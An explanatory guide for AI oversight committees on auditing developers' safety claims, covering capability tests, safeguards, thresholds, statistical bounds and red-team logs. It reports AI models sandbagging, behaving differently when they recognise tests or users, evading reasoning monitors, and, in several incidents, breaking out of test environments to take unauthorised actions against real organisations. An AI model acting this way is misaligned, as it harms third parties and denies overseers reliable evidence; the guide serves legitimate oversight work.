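Consistency checks take little effort and catch more than one might expect. Auditors who find conflicting evidence have to resolve the conflict before relying on either piece. If a draft system card lists 200 attempts at a task and an internal memo lists 20, either one of them is wrong or they describe different tests, and a member can ask which. If both documents list 200, that proves much less, because the figure may have been copied from one to the other. Under ISA 500, agreement counts for more when the evidence comes from different sources, and most when one of them is independent of the company.

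Saying that a claim was taken on trust doesn't accuse the developer of dishonesty. Under the PCAOB's general standard, auditors assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and every audit leaves some things unchecked. The danger is that members lose track of what was left unchecked. A developer can usually raise a claim's grade by giving more access, so a low grade is a reason to ask for that access.

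### A worked example

Suppose a developer's briefing contains the sentence "the model does not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon". It looks like a single claim. But auditors break down even a simple statement such as "these accounts are fair" into smaller ones: that the recorded sales took place, that the company recorded all of them, and that it valued them correctly. The developer's sentence breaks down in much the same way:

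1. The testers used the model that the company is about to release.
2. The tests measured how much the model helps novices with the work of making a weapon.
3. The testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.
4. The briefing leaves out no relevant result.
5. Somebody set a sensible threshold for "meaningful" help, and did so before seeing the results.

The model's identity is the easiest part to verify. Members can compare the version name and date in the test records with those in the release plan. Both come from the developer, so this is only a consistency check, but it could catch a company that ran its tests in March and kept training the model until May. An expert can go further with an inexpensive delegated check that compares digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the model's files that change if the files do.

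Members can make a direct check of which tests the briefing relies on by reading the test descriptions. A multiple-choice virology quiz measures what the model knows, which is only limited evidence that it can help a novice in a laboratory. A trial that compares novices working with and without the model comes much closer to testing the claim. Whether the laboratory task is similar enough to making a weapon is a delegated check, because it takes a biosecurity expert to assess. Even the expert can only offer a judgement, since nobody is going to run the trial with a real weapon.

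Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers will always say they tried hard, so members will learn more by asking how many hours the work took, how many attempts the testers made, and whether they also tested a version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse. Members can then compare the answers with the written account. They can also have an expert repeat part of the test with different prompts or better tools, which auditors call reperformance. If the score jumps, the original testers didn't try hard enough. Otherwise, members have some reassurance, though a more skilled tester might still do better. If the developer won't give an expert access, members have to take the testers' effort mostly on trust.

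Omissions are the hardest part to check because the expert can't find them by going through the reported results, just as an auditor can't find missing debts in the list of recorded ones. The expert has to look where an unreported test would leave traces, such as the log of jobs on the company's computers, invoices from outside laboratories, or messages between testers. This delegated check works well if the company's systems log every run automatically and staff can't delete entries. It won't find a test that somebody ran outside those systems, or a concern that an outside biologist raised by phone. Members have to take it on trust that there were no such tests or concerns, perhaps with a signed statement from an executive who would have to answer for it.

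Members can check the history of the threshold directly. They can read the safety policy, see its date, and find out from the minutes who approved it and whether anyone changed it after the results came in. An auditor can't verify whether the threshold is in the right place, because that depends on how much extra risk of mass death is acceptable. Members are as entitled to a view on that as the company's executives. They may also find that nobody ever defined "meaningful", in which case the test results can't yet confirm the claim.

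The claim can't be graded higher than the weakest part it depends on. Members may have confirmed the model's identity and read every test description, but the claim would still be false if the briefing left out a single bad result. If they took the briefing's completeness on trust, the whole claim counts as taken on trust.

### Whether audit methods carry over to AI

The argument for auditing AI developers in roughly the way that accountants audit companies has four premises:

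1. Developers make safety claims that other people rely on, and they have a financial interest in making them.
2. The rules for weighing evidence depend on where information comes from and who could have altered it, and not on whether it concerns money.
3. An independent checker can have the access and skill needed to test the claims.
4. The claims are specific enough, and the ways of measuring them settled enough, for a checker to find them true or false.

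If all four hold, auditors can verify a developer's safety claims much as they verify accounts.

Developers clearly have an interest in what they claim. The rules of evidence also seem to carry over well, and accountants already apply ISAE 3000 to subjects such as greenhouse gas emissions. AI makes one old problem worse. AS 1105 warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, and AI models can do something similar. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce found that leading models changed their behaviour depending on who they identified as the user. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, so testers may find the change harder to spot.

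The access and skill that audits require are partly available. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for independent audits of AI developers' claims and practices. They point out that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers, and security testers hired to break into their systems. But they accept that the two most demanding of their four proposed audit levels, in which auditors take the least on trust, aren't yet feasible. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would make a full audit very expensive.

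The weakest premise is that the claims are specific and the measures settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra works with the evaluator METR, though the post gives her personal views. She thinks outside checks are valuable, but her concern is the risk that people lose control of AI, and she considers even "nascent" a generous word for the science of that risk. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

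Cotra would rather have far more evidence than more verification of existing claims. She wants companies to publish more and outside investigators to work like scientists. Investigators would test their own hypotheses and share as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists could judge both the evidence and the investigators. She admits this has limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

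The broadest claims about an AI model's safety don't meet the requirements of audit standards. Under ISAE 3000, a checker must establish before taking on the work that there are suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Nobody has such criteria for the claim that "the risk of losing control of this model is low". An accountant following the standard would therefore have to turn down the work as an assurance engagement, unless a law required it.

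An oversight body can still learn something useful without having that whole sentence verified. Like the sentence about biological weapons, it depends on many smaller claims about what the company did, which a checker can compare with records. For instance, a checker could use files and dates to determine whether Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered every relevant run, without needing a mature science of alignment. A committee could also already commission accountants to carry out agreed-upon procedures, in which they do a fixed list of checks and report what they found without giving an overall opinion.

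Brundage and colleagues, who wrote eight months before Cotra, say that auditors can hold a company to its own written safety policy and to the law. The policy is a specific benchmark, though hardly a neutral one, since the company wrote it. They also argue that publication alone is not enough, because some details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. An oversight body may be able to see those details. It could also commission the kind of open investigation Cotra wants, whose results would need checking for omissions like any others.

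This reply is right about the smaller claims, but a model's safety is not the sum of them. A company's profit is roughly the sum of its transactions, so verifying the transactions largely verifies the profit. With a model, an auditor could confirm that every record is accurate and complete, and the model could still be dangerous in a way that none of the tests measured. People who hear that a company has "passed an audit" are unlikely to distinguish accurate records from a safe model, so a committee that commissions an audit should have the auditor list, on the first page, the claims that nobody checked.

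## Capability test results

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 after deciding that neither had reached a danger threshold it calls CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treats its recent top models as having passed CB-1, the lower threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

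An overseer will probably see this decision stated in one short sentence saying that the model falls short of CB-2. To reach that decision, people at Anthropic had to choose which version to test and how hard to try to draw out its capabilities, and then decide what the scores meant.

### From the test to the sentence

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card. Anthropic had people work on research problems with Mythos 5.2 and submit reports, which graders scored. Sixteen people took on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 took on a "rare-earth" scenario. The results were mixed:

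- The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.
- In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.
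- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

The time savings suggest that the model is dangerously useful, but the feasibility scores and poor judgement point to a limited model. Anthropic weighed this evidence and concluded that the model fell short. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

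Members can directly check the task descriptions, the grading sheet and the full list of scores, including the lowest. As a delegated check, they could also have a biologist they choose regrade some of the reports without knowing which model had helped. This would be worth doing because most of the figures are opinions. A participant who thinks the task was impossible without the model is guessing, and people are bad at guessing how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Comparing participants with a control group that attempts the same task without the model would measure how much the model helped.

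A developer's judgement about one model can also depend on its judgement about an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains that this model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. Each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, so no single increase looks alarming, and Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the method will identify a dangerous model in advance. Members can compare the scores of the last four or five models to see how much they have changed in a year.

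The wording can also change before it reaches the committee. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". Someone preparing a short briefing could easily cut that phrase. A member who compares the briefing with the draft card would notice the omission.

### Which model the testers used

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training, and also keep versions with different safeguards. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic tested the final snapshots unless it specified otherwise, and it promised to note which version each test covered. That is the right practice, though readers still have to trust the company's account.

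The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one involved a public ranking of chat models, not a test for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public couldn't download. Its announcement mentioned this, but many readers missed it, and LMArena's operators thought Meta should have been clearer. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

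The mismatch between the version Meta tested and the one it released made its model look better than it was. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the tempting mistake is to give testers an early, weaker snapshot and customers a stronger one, so the test understates what the released model can do.

Small labelling errors are common enough that members should look for them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and two days later corrected figures in three sections that had named Mythos instead of Fable. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. A member with no technical training can find this contradiction by searching for "safeguards". The contradiction matters for CB-2 because any biological safeguards left on during a test could make the model look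 less capable than it is.

A product can also contain more than one model. Fable passes some requests to a weaker model, so a score under Fable's name may include another model's answers, or leave out the tasks where this happened. OpenAI pointed out that Fable 5.2's results on one test of professional work exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). When Fable 5 came back on sale in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, recounts that an outside testing firm needed a day to find the reason. A filter was sending the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, hadn't changed.

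Digital fingerprints can show whether the tested file matches the release file, but they can't show which file produced a particular answer. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof of inference can show this. The developer first commits to a fingerprint of the weights. With each answer, its computers then produce a short proof that the model with that fingerprint computed the answer from the given input. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights.

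Proving which model gave an answer takes a lot of computation. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM could do it for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but a single proof took up to 15 minutes. A method that needs less computation relies on the security features of some data-centre chips, which can sign a record of the software they loaded. Committee members then have to trust the chip maker and whoever set up the software. An expert working for the committee could use either method for a delegated check on which model answered, but would still need to find out whether the developer had reported all the answers.

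### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation can fail in several ways, all of which make a model look safer than it is. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the teams reported "significant operational issues" that came at least partly from the product and its tools rather than the model's own limits. The teams might have written better reports with a better interface, which a well-funded weapons programme could build. This doesn't overturn Anthropic's conclusion, but it means the result of 3 out of 10 is not an upper limit.

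Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually record a failure, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The 92% figure is the relevant one if the user can recognise a success, and the 5% figure if they can't. Recognising a success is easy with a computer attack, which either works or doesn't, but with a proposed pathogen it might take weeks in a laboratory.

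Testers also decide how much computing the model may use. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, but runs its safety tests at the lowest setting, which reflects most everyday use. Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but the safety results then describe the model at a lower reasoning effort than the capability results do, and the people who most want to misuse it will probably choose the higher setting.

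A model doesn't always score best at its maximum effort setting, so testers need to try several settings. In its June corrections, Anthropic changed the effort level it reported as Fable 5's best on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high".

The budget a developer gives a model in a capability test can be small. In one automated biology test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic allowed the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments developers count to measure how much a model reads and writes. That is about $50 of use at the list price, and a state that wanted a new weapon would spend more.

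Fine-tuning, or extra training on a small set of examples, is the most demanding form of elicitation. It can bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't. Testers should certainly do it if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal the weights.

Although members of the oversight body can't tell whether a prompt was clever, they can ask for a chart of the model's score against the money or time spent on the test. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, they hadn't found the most the model can do. Members can check this in about a minute. An expert could then rerun some of the tasks with ten times the budget.

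Testers sometimes deliberately use less expertise than they have. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. It told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like an adversary with no specialised knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Because of how the experts prompted the model, this is good evidence of what amateurs could get from it but weak evidence of what trained biologists could. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group, so an oversight body would need to have an expert read them there.

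### Results with and without safeguards

A model may refuse a dangerous request because it can't help or because a safeguard stops it. The difference matters if someone later gets round the safeguard, so members need results from before and after the developer adds its protections. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) showed why, using older models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Capability scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

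In a more recent example, SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one snapshot but had different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test involved requests for help getting round the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
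| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Refusal training only, first version | 2.1% |
| Refusal training only, updated version | 100% |
| All safeguards, as in the product | 100% |

Without safeguards, the model scored 69.8% on the task, so it was quite good at something dangerous. Before OpenAI updated it, almost the only protection was a set of filters outside the model. SecureBio notes that people can bypass those filters and that OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. A committee that saw only the figure for the finished product would have seen 100% both before and after the update, and would not have learned that a layer of protection had been missing.

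Refusals can also distort capability scores. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the rest correctly. It scores 30% if the testers count refusals as wrong answers and 60% if they leave them out. SecureBio leaves refusals out, explaining that its scores describe what the model can do when it answers. By this method, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. A member who sees a low score should ask how the testers counted refusals.

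Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The fallback model needs testing too. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

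A hidden safeguard is worse for testers than a visible one because they can't allow for it. In June, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in the Fable 5 card about measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help in building advanced language models. Anyone who tested Fable 5's ability to do AI research with those measures in place could have got a falsely low score.

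### When the company set the threshold

Anthropic defined the CB-2 threshold before it tested Mythos 5.2, as it should have. But it defined the threshold in words, without saying what test score would cross it. If the best report had scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility, Anthropic could have called that either a crossing or another near miss.

Some tests have no threshold. For an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work, OpenAI admitted in a passage Turner quotes: "We do not yet have an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift." This is honest, and fine for a new test, but it means that no result could have counted against the release. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI uses to judge each danger level from "additional informational assessments". Members can use the list to see which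 tests could have changed the decision, and whether any test has moved between the two headings since the last release.

A company can have a threshold and still set aside a result that reaches it. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 with no refusal training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart and used simulated people as targets. Both objections may well be right. But the simulated targets were part of the test's design from the start, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have objected to them if the score had been reassuring.

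Thresholds sometimes work against a company's interests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, based on a few days of tests on the then-unreleased model Astra, it "cannot rule out" the highest level of danger in its framework. One of OpenAI's conditions for that level is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" is vague, but OpenAI still assigned Astra that level and later released the model with it.

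Even a numerical threshold can leave room for argument when an estimate is close to it, because the decision then depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected strongly when Anthropic then decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold.

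Before testing starts, a committee can ask the developer for a page listing each test and the result that would change the release decision. If members keep a dated copy, they can compare it with the actual results afterward without needing technical expertise.

### Whether the model recognised the test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises one, the results won't show how it behaves with customers. It might act more carefully in a safety test, or do worse on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

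In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of its automated behaviour tests. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. It also found that, in some tests, the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and worries about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A small drop can also have other causes, such as training that favoured other skills.

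Counts like these include only what the model wrote down, so a low count is less reassuring when the model can keep thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it also rated the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

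Members can ask how often the model recognised that it was being tested, but they need an expert to find out whether this changed the results. The expert can run the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one and compare the scores. The expert can also fine-tune the model briefly on the task. If its score jumps, the original score was too low, either because the model was holding back or because the test failed to draw out its full ability. Developers can also compare tests with real use. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Realistic material like this is harder for a model to distinguish from real work.

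If a model writes nothing about being tested, nobody can yet show that it didn't notice the test. The oversight body's members and the developer both have to take it on trust that it didn't.

### What a clean result rules out

Developers often report that a model did nothing wrong in a certain number of test runs. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and is simple to calculate.

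Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. This doesn't strongly rule out a failure rate of 1%, because a model that fails once in every 100 runs on average would get through 300 without a failure about one time in 20.

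If a model received a million requests a day, all of the kind tested, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. If only one request in a thousand were of that kind, there would still be ten failures a day. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

The same calculation applies to the CB-2 exercise, in which at most 32 people took part across two scenarios. Even if each had written a separate report and none had produced a workable plan, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 9%, so up to one in 11 similar people might succeed. Because the participants worked in teams, there were fewer separate results and the bound is higher.

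Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than the formula suggests because the runs aren't independent. If testers run 30 different prompts ten times each, they may learn little more from the 300 runs than they would from 30, in which case the bound is closer to 10%. Nobody can calculate a bound for the "100%" in SecureBio's refusal results without a count of the separate requests tested.

Customers' requests aren't a random sample of the testers' prompts. An attacker keeps changing the wording until something works, then may share it with others. The failure rate for that prompt could be close to 100%, even if the rate across the developer's whole test set is tiny. The 3/*n* bound accounts only for chance in sampling, so it doesn't cover kinds of request that the testers never thought of.

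### What reviews of system cards have found

System cards have become very long but are still hard to verify. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysis found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on private test methods, very large computing budgets, or versions of the model that the public can't use. It also found that Anthropic did better than OpenAI and Google at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing when test questions had leaked into training data, though it had stopped disclosing some of those details.

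In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this in its card for the model, but under a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers considered it the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows, and they found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A member who reads only the summary would miss such a result, but could get it on one page by asking for every test on which the model did worse than its predecessor.

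In a 2025 survey of seven systems, Bowen and colleagues found that only o1 had detailed test results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only results with them for Gemini 1.5. Meta's evidence on chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1 was essentially a one-sentence statement that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. The leading American developers' reporting has improved a lot since then, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results for versions with and without safeguards.

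Outside evaluators have begun to agree on what a report should disclose. For example, SecureBio reviewed its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. But Anthropic ran most of its tests of the 5.1 models itself, and no such standard binds a developer's own testers. A committee could still ask those testers to review their work against AEF-1 and explain each point they don't meet.

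### Questions a member can ask

Members will get better answers from the people who ran the tests than from the executive presenting the results. None of these questions needs technical knowledge, and the developer should be able to answer most of them from existing records.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Is this the model you will release? | Matching fingerprints for the tested and release files, every change since the test, and the name of any fallback model |
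| Was the score still rising when you stopped? | A chart of the score against spending, with the tools and the number of attempts per task |
| What can the model do with its safeguards off? | A separate result for each layer of protection, and an explanation of how the testers counted refusals |
| What result would have stopped the release? | A document older than the results, and a reason for every test the company later set aside |
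| Did the model recognise the tests? | How often it mentioned being tested, and its scores on artificial and realistic versions of the same task |
| How many separate cases are behind "no failures"? | The number of different prompts, the runs per prompt, and the upper bound on the failure rate |
| What got worse since the last model? | A full list, including results that the summary leaves out |
| What would you test with another month? | Specific gaps, and whether any of them could change the conclusion |

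The company can answer "we don't know" to some of these questions, especially whether the model recognises when it is being tested, as long as the claim in its briefing reflects that uncertainty. But it must be able to name a result that would have stopped the release. If nobody at the company can, members have learned that the tests were never going to change the decision.

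## Red-team logs and test transcripts

Every score and refusal rate in a system card comes from individual test runs, and the developer normally keeps a record of each one. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the prompts, the model's output and its actions. A red-team log covers a series of red-teaming attempts and points to their transcripts. Members of an oversight body who doubt a summary will want these records because they are the closest thing to first-hand evidence that a developer has, but a part-time committee can do little with them on its own.

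### What a log contains

Suppose a draft system card contains this sentence: "Outside testing found weaknesses in the model's chemical safeguards, which we have fixed." The log behind it might have an entry like this invented one:

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who tried | One freelance chemist who had never attacked an AI model before |
| For how long | Two sessions, 11 hours in total |
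| With what access | A near-final snapshot with refusal training on and filters off |
| What succeeded | 3 of 64 attempts produced a usable answer |
| What the developer fixed | Extra refusal training, nine days later |
| What the developer retested | The same three prompts, once each, all refused |

A member of the oversight body can learn from this entry without knowing chemistry. One newcomer working for 11 hours is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The filters were off, so the entry contains no evidence about them. The word "fixed" is too strong, because the model may have learned to refuse those three prompts and little else. A better retest would have the same chemist try new wordings. The log should also include the failed attempts, since without them nobody can tell how hard the chemist tried.

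A summary can also misdescribe the test runs by accident. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card had described a change to the grading of one test, but the runs behind the published scores didn't include that change. A reader could have found the error only by comparing the card with the test records. Members can check for such errors by picking a few sentences from a draft card and asking for the log entries behind them.

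### Why raw transcripts are hard to use

Under the auditors' rules, an original transcript is better evidence than a summary of it, but the quantity of transcripts makes them difficult to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has searched about 40,000 of its old test transcripts, which contain close to four million messages, or about 100 per transcript, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Some runs are far longer. Those in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

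Transcripts are also hard to interpret, even for the company that trained the model. In July, Anthropic blamed these break-ins mostly on a faulty test set-up because it believed the models' written reasoning, which described the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic (2026) had revised this view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

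A committee member who read that transcript in July would probably have accepted the company's first explanation. Finding the error in that explanation required experiments on the model, which only an expert with access to the model can run.

Outsiders can't always get the transcripts. Anthropic published one from these incidents but withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. Congressman Greg Casar asked for the logs and didn't get them. Anthropic had assured him that its product safeguards would have prevented the incidents, and his office objected that no outsider could evaluate this without the logs. Professional reviewers sometimes work without them too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of that report.

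### Anthropic's search of its own test runs

Anthropic began looking for these incidents because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped running them the same day.

In the tests, a model had to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. In some tests this was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic published the results of its review on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April.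 Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

The review was quick because Anthropic used AI agents to search for the relevant records, but the agents missed some. In August, staff were gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently, when they found another set of tests that had also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic's public account had been wrong about the number of incidents and the date of the earliest. The company corrected it on 9 September, a week after Casar asked whether the three incidents were the only ones.

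Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from training. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan picked out. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

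The figure of 141,006 counts only the runs that Anthropic had gathered. Someone could have read every one of them perfectly and still missed the fourth incident, which was in a different set. The search behind the 481 million figure covered "many" of the tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so it presumably left some out too.

As with omitted tests, the best way to find missing transcripts is to check records that someone else keeps. Irregular had built the tests in all four incidents, so if it kept its own list of runs, comparing that list with Anthropic's might have exposed the gap in July. An expert would have to make the comparison, but any member can ask who drew up the company's list and what it leaves out. Asking for the records can also help, because Anthropic found the missing set while preparing material for an outsider.

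In its August risk report, Anthropic argued in part that automated monitoring of its transcripts would reveal serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz questioned whether it would, since the company had noticed none of these break-ins until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

### Nine runs out of 43

AISI detected similar behaviour in its own tests the same month, also without reading transcripts at first. It had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and staff then examined the runs using automated scans and expert reading. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the model had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no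 evidence of real-world harm.

The behaviour had begun three days before general network monitoring raised the alert. AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had this failure in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." A committee can ask who monitors a dangerous test while it is running and whether they can stop it. Asking these questions takes far less time than reading the transcripts afterwards.

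Both AISI and Anthropic have read the AISI transcripts. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published its study of why the models misbehaved, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test and AISI in blaming the model, so a committee could reasonably give more weight to the points where they agree.

### A log that nobody kept

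Anthropic pays outside contractors to help train its models by talking to them and rating their answers. In May 2025, the company began using filters that block help with biological weapons, but they didn't run on anything the contractors sent until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped even a less expert person trying to make a weapon. The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the filters' logging as well as their blocking, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Anyone looking at the alerts would have seen none from the contractors, whether or not any of them had misused the models.

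The raw conversations still existed, so Anthropic could go back to them. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and others on the platforms had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. A committee might still ask for a sample of the 757, since employees can misuse a model too.

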